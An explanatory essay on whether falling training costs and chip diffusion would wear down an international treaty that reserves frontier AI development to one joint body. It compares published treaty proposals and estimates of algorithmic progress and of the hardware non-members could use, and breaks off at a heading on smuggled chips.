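# Would cheaper algorithms and diffusion erode an AI monopoly created by treaty?

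## What a treaty monopoly on AI is and why cheaper training threatens it

Under a treaty monopoly on AI, states agree that only one jointly run body may develop AI above a set level. Companies, universities and national laboratories may still build and use weaker systems. Advocates hope to end the race between rival developers, which rewards cutting corners on safety, and to keep the most dangerous systems in one guarded place. But some states may refuse to join, and they and groups working inside them would still have chips and engineers. The computing power needed to build an AI system of a given ability has been falling since at least 2012. How long the monopoly lasts depends largely on how fast it keeps falling and how much computing power non-members can assemble.

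### Compute and the thresholds that rest on it

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to adjust the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit a large body of data. The computing power this takes is called compute and is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest training runs up to then at about 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 3,000 years.

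Inference, or running a finished model, is far cheaper than training. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare a training cost on the order of $100 million with an operating cost of as little as a few cents per use. Many more groups can therefore run a model than could have built it, and a treaty that controls only training does little to limit the use of a model once others have copies.

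A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a treaty forbids or monitors a training run. Drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict that before training. Compute is a proxy that inspectors can observe, because chips are physical, expensive and made by a narrow supply chain, whereas software and data are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

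Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of training compute yields, keeps rising as methods and data improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses two functions to relate investment to performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f_h*(*i*), where *f_h* stands for the price performance of hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = *f_a*(*b*), where *f_a* stands for algorithmic efficiency. Both functions improve with time. The treaty's threshold is a cap on *b*. Cheaper chips let more groups afford a given *b* but don't change how capable a model trained under the cap can be. Better algorithms do change this, because a run that stops just below the cap produces a stronger model each year. Catch-up progress is the yearly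 fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP this year will need about 3 × 10^24 next year.

### The proposals

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what they call an International Monopoly with other ways for states to govern powerful AI. Under a non-proliferation regime, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons, a club of great powers keeps the technology, agrees on norms for its use and compensates the countries that go without. Such regimes have precedents and need little inspection inside the club, but its members may keep racing one another. Under verifiable limits, inspectors check that nobody, including the great powers, trains AI beyond an agreed cap. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms-control treaties dating back to 1868 and find none in which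 major powers accepted such a check on a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

The International Monopoly, an idea from the first years of nuclear weapons, gets round this problem by leaving much less to inspect. While states keep large data centres, inspectors have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Under a monopoly, one body controls the chips that advanced AI requires, so inspectors mainly have to check that nobody else has gathered enough of them. This advantage lasts only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name continued algorithmic progress as a key caveat. They consider non-proliferation the most feasible of the options and think it is too soon to say which would work best.

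Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a form the joint body might take in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) A global moratorium would bar everyone except MAGIC from training models above a compute threshold. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the threshold, and would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that don't join. MAGIC's facility would not be connected to the internet, and its vetted staff would each see only part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that gains in efficiency weaken a compute cap, and propose that the consortium lower the cap over time.

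The research group Forethought proposes a more recent design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under its draft treaty, members could train models above 10^27 FLOP only with the joint project's approval, and the threshold could change as algorithms improve. The founders would be the United States, four close English-speaking allies and several countries that the chip industry depends on. China could join but would not be a founder. Non-members that stay below the threshold would get a share of the profits and access to the project's models, and those that do not would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", because it thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. A monopoly that lasted three years might therefore be enough for Forethought but fall well short of the long-term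 basis for safe regulation that Hausenloy and colleagues want.

The most detailed rules come from a proposal for a halt rather than a monopoly. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, drafted a treaty under which nobody, including a joint body, may develop AI above the set level. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site inspectors. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can already download many of them from the internet and they can't be recalled.

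A cap on chips backs up the caps on training by limiting how much computation an unmonitored cluster, a group of chips that inspectors do not watch, can do. No such cluster could exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the computing speed of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

| Proposal | Limit | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
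|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring above | 10^22 FLOP | About a week |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of older models above | 10^23 FLOP | About ten weeks |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training above | 10^24 FLOP | About two years |
| Forethought | Project's approval needed above | 10^27 FLOP | About 2,000 years |

Real training runs waste part of a chip's capacity, so the true times are longer. Breaking the 10^24 FLOP limit on an exempt cluster would mean running it for two years or more, and the cluster rule is meant to make it take that long. But the rule protects against a dangerous capability only while that capability needs 10^24 FLOP. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^23, the same cluster could train a model with that capability in a few months.

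The thousandfold gap between the two bans matters just as much. Scher and colleagues set their threshold below the compute used to train some models of the day, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. The 10^27 threshold is above the largest training runs Belfield knew of in 2025. Members could therefore keep training at that scale without breaching the treaty, and every gain in efficiency would make the resulting models more capable.

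No treaty exists that creates an AI monopoly or halts AI development. In November 2026, however, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### Why a monopoly differs from a halt

Under a halt, the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, is supposed to stand still. Non-members then approach a fixed target, and treaty members have no newer AI to respond with. Under a monopoly, the joint body can keep advancing while a non-member works its way up to the reserved level. Forethought proposes that the joint body pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead. The joint body can also use its better AI for policing. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that holders of the best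 models could use them to find flaws in software before weaker models exploit them.

A drawback of a monopoly is that it keeps producing things worth stealing. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a case in which MAGIC, for the sake of safety, looks for ways to reach a given capability with smaller models, which are better understood. If those methods spread, other developers could apply them to the largest models available and get a large jump in capability. Safety research would then have helped them catch up faster, when the treaty is meant to slow them down.

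The lead would also grow only if the joint body tried to extend it. MAGIC would start from the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and try to rebuild that capability in a provably safe form. If it succeeded, it would expand slowly. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. If MAGIC waited five years, this would look much like a halt from the outside, because catch-up progress would continue while the frontier stood still.

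Some opponents reject any exemption for the joint body. They argue that a compute cap is needed because nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and a treaty does not change that. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is surely safe, states will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, it might be catastrophic for the joint body as well, however good its security. They also argue that a rule with no exceptions is easier to defend in public than one that lets a privileged group do what it forbids to everyone else.

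This dilemma overlooks that part of the danger comes from haste and from the number of developers, and a body with no close competitor is free to stop a training run halfway. But stopping helps only if its staff can recognise trouble, and Scher and colleagues hold that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make advanced AI share human values. Even so, they list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their halt. The disagreement is thus partly about whether the safety research should come before the joint project or take place within it. It also affects how long the monopoly would last, because a joint body that takes the objection seriously will move slowly and have a smaller lead.

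### A fixed capability and a relative lead

A monopoly could fail in two ways. A non-member could reach a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, or it could match the best system the monopoly has at the time. A non-member may well be able to do the first but not the second.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of three developers with large, moderate and small compute budgets. At first, none of them can build an AI model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the developer with the large budget becomes able to build one, then the developer with the moderate budget, and eventually even an individual. By then the large developer is far beyond X. The same improvements cause both the spread of X, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the rise in what any given budget can achieve, which they call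 the performance effect.

Which question matters more depends on the danger. If the fear is that a rival state will overtake the treaty members in military or economic power, their relative lead matters more. If quite modest AI is enough for a bioweapon, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a monopoly at the cutting edge is not enough, and the world would also need some form of global verification. Compute thresholds may miss some harmful capabilities altogether. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar design tools could play a crucial part in developing bioweapons.

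### The erosion argument and the case for a lasting lead

The argument that cheaper training will wear a monopoly down concerns fixed capabilities first of all. It runs as follows.

1. The treaty reserves a dangerous capability for the joint body by banning all other training runs above a threshold. On the day the treaty takes effect, the capability needs more compute than the threshold allows.
2. Methods and data improve, so the compute needed for that capability falls every year.
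3. Once the requirement drops below the threshold, a member's company can build the capability without breaking the rule, and inspectors who look only for larger runs will miss it.
4. Non-members never accepted the threshold. A shortage of chips is what holds them back, and the shortage eases as the requirement falls and as their own stock grows.
5. Non-members need not invent the better methods themselves. They can read published research, steal secrets, or start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They can also use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
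6. At some date the compute that a non-member can gather exceeds what the capability requires, and the monopoly on that capability is over. If an unmonitored cluster is large enough for the work, the treaty's members may not find out in time.

It is hard to dispute that cheaper training threatens a treaty monopoly, but the timing is very uncertain. Past efficiency gains came from a competitive field in which much research was published openly. Under a monopoly, many of the best-funded researchers would work for one secretive body and most others would work under a cap, so non-members might improve more slowly than the historical trend suggests. Even without a treaty, Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish and that their advances now spread mainly when employees changed companies. Non-members could also improve faster than the trend suggests,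 because a single invention is sometimes worth years of ordinary progress.

Defenders of a lasting lead accept that capabilities spread but deny that the leader has to fall back. A better method improves a large training run as well as a small one, so whoever has the most compute still reaches each new capability first. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million and that of GPT-4, three years later, at reportedly up to $100 million. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that AI may come to produce insights that build on one another, and the gap would then widen on its own. They suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might see no hope of catching up, and the head start would deter rivals with far less inspection than a cap requires.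 Forethought goes further and suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves AI.

This is a good reply to the worry about relative position, as long as the joint body keeps spending and keeps its methods secret. It is weaker where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since, so latecomers could catch up. Nobody knows which dangerous capabilities have such a ceiling.

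The joint body's lead is useful against a fixed capability in the wrong hands only if the body can turn that lead into protection. This may be possible in software, where a defender with the better model can repair flaws before an attacker finds them. In biology, though, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop.

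## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

The MIRI treaty draft assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and found that their error bars ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of that spread comes from limited data, and the rest comes from researchers measuring different things and calling them all algorithmic progress.

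Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody already has. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because the comparison requires a training run that never took place, such as one with 2012 methods and today's compute. Researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Catch-up progress is also likely to be faster, because latecomers know that the capability is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. A non-member working towards a fixed capability depends on catch-up progress, while frontier progress affects whether the joint body can stay ahead.

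### Following the cheapest model

The direct way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a capability level, note each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. If the line falls by *s* powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* = 10^*s* each year, and the halving time in months is 12 × log 2 / log *r*. The halving time is 7.6 months for a threefold yearly fall and 3.6 months for a tenfold one.

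Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, applied this method to models from March 2023 to September 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, and the scores came from an index by the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten standard tests. Scher considered every fifth point on the index and drew a line for each of the twelve levels that had enough models.

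The twelve slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, eight successive record-holders over more than two years give a fall by a factor of 8.6 a year. At 45, six models within seven months give a yearly factor of about 30,000. At 50, just two models, released five weeks apart, give 2.1. Scher reports a median of 16 times a year and a weighted mean of 57, which the title rounds to 60. Scher chose the weights by judgement, and the mean depends heavily on the slope at 45. Without that slope, the same weights give about 25. Scher's forecast for the following year, which also draws on earlier studies, was 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

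A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the high rates easier to believe. Scher estimated that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold per year.

But comparing pairs of models can also mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year. That rate of improvement in methods is implausible. The gap arose because OpenAI trained its model more efficiently than xAI did.

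### Statistical models of compute, capability and time

The alternative is to assume a formula that relates compute, capability and time, and fit it to many models at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* for models from 2012 to 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Developers have since put much of their effort into post-training, so the figure is best treated as an estimate for the period studied, not for the present.

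A later model by Ho and colleagues (2025) shows how such an estimate works and where it can go wrong. It takes the capability of a model to be

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with 10^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but little else, and they had twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama series. Since *k* sits in the exponent, small errors in it matter a great deal. Halving *k* would turn a sixfold yearly reduction into a 36-fold one. Their main result was six times a year, but another way of fitting the same formula gave 20. Lines through the cheapest models, which they used as a check, gave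 about ten.

Statistical models have the advantage of using all the data, including AI models that set no record for low compute use, but they need assumptions that may be false. One of Ho's models assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model implies. Ho concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

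After reviewing this evidence, Ho guesses that the compute needed falls by a factor of about ten each year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Some support comes from OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which is not part of the disputed datasets. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year.

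| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 6 times (2 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median | Fitted lines, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | The same lines, weighted by judgement | About 60 times | 2 months |
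| Scher, forecast | Judgement from the lines and earlier studies | 20 times (2 to 200) | 2.8 months |
| Ho (2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

### The dispute over the higher figures

One critic of Scher's estimate objected that it depended on inefficient starting models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have reached their scores by using a great deal of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next competent developer to reach it will seem to have made a huge advance. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but thought the drop was large for the removal of so few data points and preferred the median.

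The critic also suggested keeping two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This seems right for a treaty, because a joint body staffed by the best engineers would presumably reach a new capability with fairly efficient methods, and latecomers would have less room to reduce the compute needed. The median of 16 is therefore a better starting point than 60, though it may also be too high.

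Contaminated tests are another reason for caution. Questions from public tests end up in training data over time, and developers learn to tune their models to the tests that customers look at, so later, cheaper models score higher than their abilities warrant. Scher accepts this as a limitation. Ho would lower the estimated rates only slightly to account for it, because some of newer models' gains carry over to work that no test covers.

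The hardest disagreement is over reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Later models are more likely to have had this training, which raises their scores for the same training compute but makes them use more inference compute on each question. The critic argues that training compute therefore no longer measures all the compute a capability requires. Scher replied that reasoning training is an algorithmic advance like any other, and that the inference cost is usually trivial for someone intent on harm. In one study, for example, language models wrote working exploits for software flaws for about $24 each. The critic answered that today's models are not yet dangerous enough for that argument to apply, and that running costs do matter for tasks with economic value.

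Both points are right, but they apply to different threats. If the treaty is meant to keep a weapon recipe from a small group, the group needs the recipe only once and can afford a long, expensive answer, so the gains from reasoning training count in full. A state that wants millions of AI workers has to pay for inference every day, so a fall in training compute overstates how far it has caught up.

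By the end, Scher and the critic had similar forecasts of how much less compute a model would need a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher's central forecast was a twentyfold reduction, and the critic's was about thirteenfold. Neither thought threefold was still a reasonable figure for catch-up progress.

### Better data and better use of scale

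If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released nearly six years earlier. A gain that large is puzzling because the two models have much the same basic design.

Better data is likely one reason the compute needed for a capability falls. Early developers trained on loosely filtered web pages. Later developers clean and select the text, pay experts to write more, and have existing models generate examples, including by distillation. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in a year. Ho thinks data may account for most of the gains, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text still found very fast progress.

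Replications of GPT-2 give a rough idea of how much different improvements have reduced the cost of training. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2's largest version, and by 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its performance for $73. Steven Byrnes, who doubts the fast estimates, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that keeps the chips busier, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they would reduce it 40-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Byrnes estimates that the core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the adoption of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

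Records from a competition to retrain a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on eight H100s show a similar rate. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used them to calculate that the training compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2-fold if better data and better use of it are counted. Gundlach doubts that data quality alone explains much of the difference. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and would have done much better with a larger collection of similar quality that the model saw once.

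These low rates do not refute the higher ones, because they come from models far smaller than any a treaty would reserve and leave out reasoning training and most gains from distillation. An early study of reasoning models by Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that reasoning training alone gave roughly a tenfold gain on some tests of science and mathematics. The low rates are better read as a floor, showing the gains developers can get by adjusting a small training run without adding chips or learning from a stronger model.

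The other answer to the puzzle is that some inventions improve efficiency more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A thirtyfold increase in compute thus roughly quadrupled the Transformer's advantage, with no change to either algorithm.

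This matters because most statistical estimates assume that an invention saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a laboratory adopts the Transformer and then trains ever larger models for five years without inventing anything, its efficiency relative to the LSTM still rises every year. An analyst who ignores scale will mistake that rise for a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they measured came from just two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Chinchilla scaling, introduced in 2022, is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The gains from several smaller refinements to the Transformer should have multiplied to 3.5-fold, but the refinements together gave only 1.3-fold.

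Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, so that efficiency doubles every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months without it. Gundlach and colleagues spread the smaller gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives growth of 1.58 times a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Much of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch to the Transformer, so in most years progress at that scale was slower still.

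The 21,400-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, or less than 10^17 for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 10^23. Nobody knows whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing at the same rate over that distance. Testing this would require training an LSTM at 10^23 FLOP, which nobody is likely to fund. The study also took its figure for data from earlier literature and ignored post-training. It may understate the role of scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that increase with compute.

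Growth in scale cannot explain all the progress either, since Ho observes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. How much it distorts an estimate also depends on what is compared. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Compute grows little in that time, so growth in scale inflates their figures only slightly. Scher's lines are less exposed to the problem because they follow actual models at a fixed capability, and a fall in the compute those models needed is real whatever caused it. It is unclear whether the fall would continue if the largest training runs stopped growing.

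Under a treaty monopoly, scale-dependent methods, which save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, help the side with more chips. An invention that saves a non-member half its compute at 10^24 FLOP might save the joint body nine tenths at 10^27. Such methods also make a cap on training runs somewhat stronger than the threefold assumption in the MIRI draft implies, because developers who must stay below the cap cannot get the larger savings above it.

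### Falling prices and the acceleration of 2026

Falling prices also bear on the pace of progress, but they don't measure the rate of catch-up in training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. After setting aside the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated that better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI compared prices per unit of text and found that they fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three levels of capability.

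These figures describe the price of using a model, which falls when chips get cheaper, when sellers accept lower margins, and when developers distil a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. None of these necessarily reduces the compute needed to train the large model. Training compute and running costs can even move in opposite directions. The newer of the two Qwen models took an eleventh of the training compute but wrote about seven times as much text to answer the same tests, and Scher estimated that running the tests on it cost at least ten times more. Price trends help estimate how many groups can afford to use a capability once a model is available to them, but not when a non-member could train its own model.

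The other measurement uses pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Developers test a pretrained model on text it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), they take the probability *p* that the model gave it based on the preceding text. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly to give developers a shared measure for safety limits. All the losses were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code.

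Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed this record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

This evidence does not justify multiplying the catch-up rate by seven. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, so outsiders cannot separate better methods from bigger training runs. Raschka (2026) regrets this omission in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Some of the jump may also come from a backlog of improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. The record fits that account. Mowshowitz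 (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but nevertheless expects the acceleration to continue.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, a point Kaplan (2026) raised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 the mismatch runs the other way, with loss breaking its trend while two broad indices of capability have not. To explain the gap, METR researchers proposed in December that models may differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet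 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even if better methods explain most of the acceleration, it took place at the frontier, inside one of the richest laboratories, which has not published the methods. The acceleration is evidence that large gains in pretraining were still available in 2026, although many people had thought for several years that they were running out. It can't be used to estimate how soon a non-member could achieve the same gains.

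### Choosing a rate for a world with a treaty

All these rates come from a period of open competition, and a treaty monopoly would change the funding, chip supply and publication behind them. Anyone using them to assess a monopoly has to judge how much of the historical rate would continue.

Private developers would have less money because they could no longer hope to sell the most advanced models. This might slow improvements in data, which are one of the main sources of progress and on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A non-member government with military reasons to catch up could replace some of that spending, but chips would be harder to replace. Researchers need them for experiments as well as for the final training run, and many ideas that look good in a small test fail in a large one. Forethought adds that inventions whose benefits depend on scale are easier to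 notice in large runs, where even a clumsy version shows a clear gain. Non-members confined to small clusters would miss some of these inventions and gain less from those they found. If the joint body also kept its methods and models to itself, latecomers would lose the examples that make catching up faster than going first.

The slowdown would probably not be immediate. Engineers outside the joint body would keep their existing knowledge, and many published methods have not yet been applied to the models that need the least compute. AI systems that do AI research might also make up for some of the lost money and staff. A reasonable forecast would therefore start near Ho's ten times a year and let the rate decline towards two or three times a year if the treaty holds back chips and knowledge. If the treaty only limits the size of training runs and leaves research open, there is little reason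 to expect the rate to decline much.

The compute needed for a capability would fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in nine months at Scher's twentyfold annual rate, in one year at Ho's tenfold rate, and in almost three years at the 2.2-fold rate that Gundlach found for small models with better data. An assessor who picks the slow rate because a treaty ought to slow research is assuming that the treaty's restrictions work, and so should not count that rate as evidence that they will.

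## Estimating the hardware that non-members could use

How soon more efficient training helps a non-member depends on how many chips it can use. It may own clusters too small for the treaty to cover, keep chips it bought earlier, smuggle more in, rent them abroad, or make its own. Most of the public evidence concerns China. Since 2022 American export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips, much as a treaty would restrict a non-member's.

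### From chips to training compute

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 50 per cent use, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year, and 10,000 perform about 1.6 × 10^26. Each H100-equivalent therefore supplies about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
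|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2 days | 6 years |
| 81,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 9 months |
| 1.8 million | 2.8 × 10^28 | 18 minutes | 13 days |

These times assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips at 50 per cent use would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than four. The last row is an upper limit on computing power, because no country could put all its chips into one training run. The chips have many owners, and most are already being used to run existing models.

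### Exempt clusters and chips from before the treaty

Owners of clusters within the 16-chip limit need not declare them, so any figure for this source is a guess. Scher and colleagues expect few unregistered chips to remain once members have registered the larger clusters. But even a small share of the world's chips could be a lot of hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 newsletter article, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If 1 per cent of these were in exempt clusters, the 200,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 12,500 clusters of the largest permitted size. Authorities could look for exempt clusters through sales records, the repair trade, undercover purchases and whistleblowers, though none of these would give a reliable count.

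Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Under their timetable, members would register clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the remaining clusters above the limit would take up to two years.

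This suggests a working range of 1,000 to 10,000 chips for a secret cluster. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks, but even one of 10,000 would need six years to reach Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP.

Sales records make it easier to estimate how many chips a state bought before the treaty. ChinaTalk estimates China's legal imports since 2020 at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Inspectors could compare such records with the clusters owners declare, and use satellite images and electricity data to check the largest sites.

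The longer negotiations last, the more chips there will be to find. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Sales have grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts, and that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres.

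### Smuggled chips

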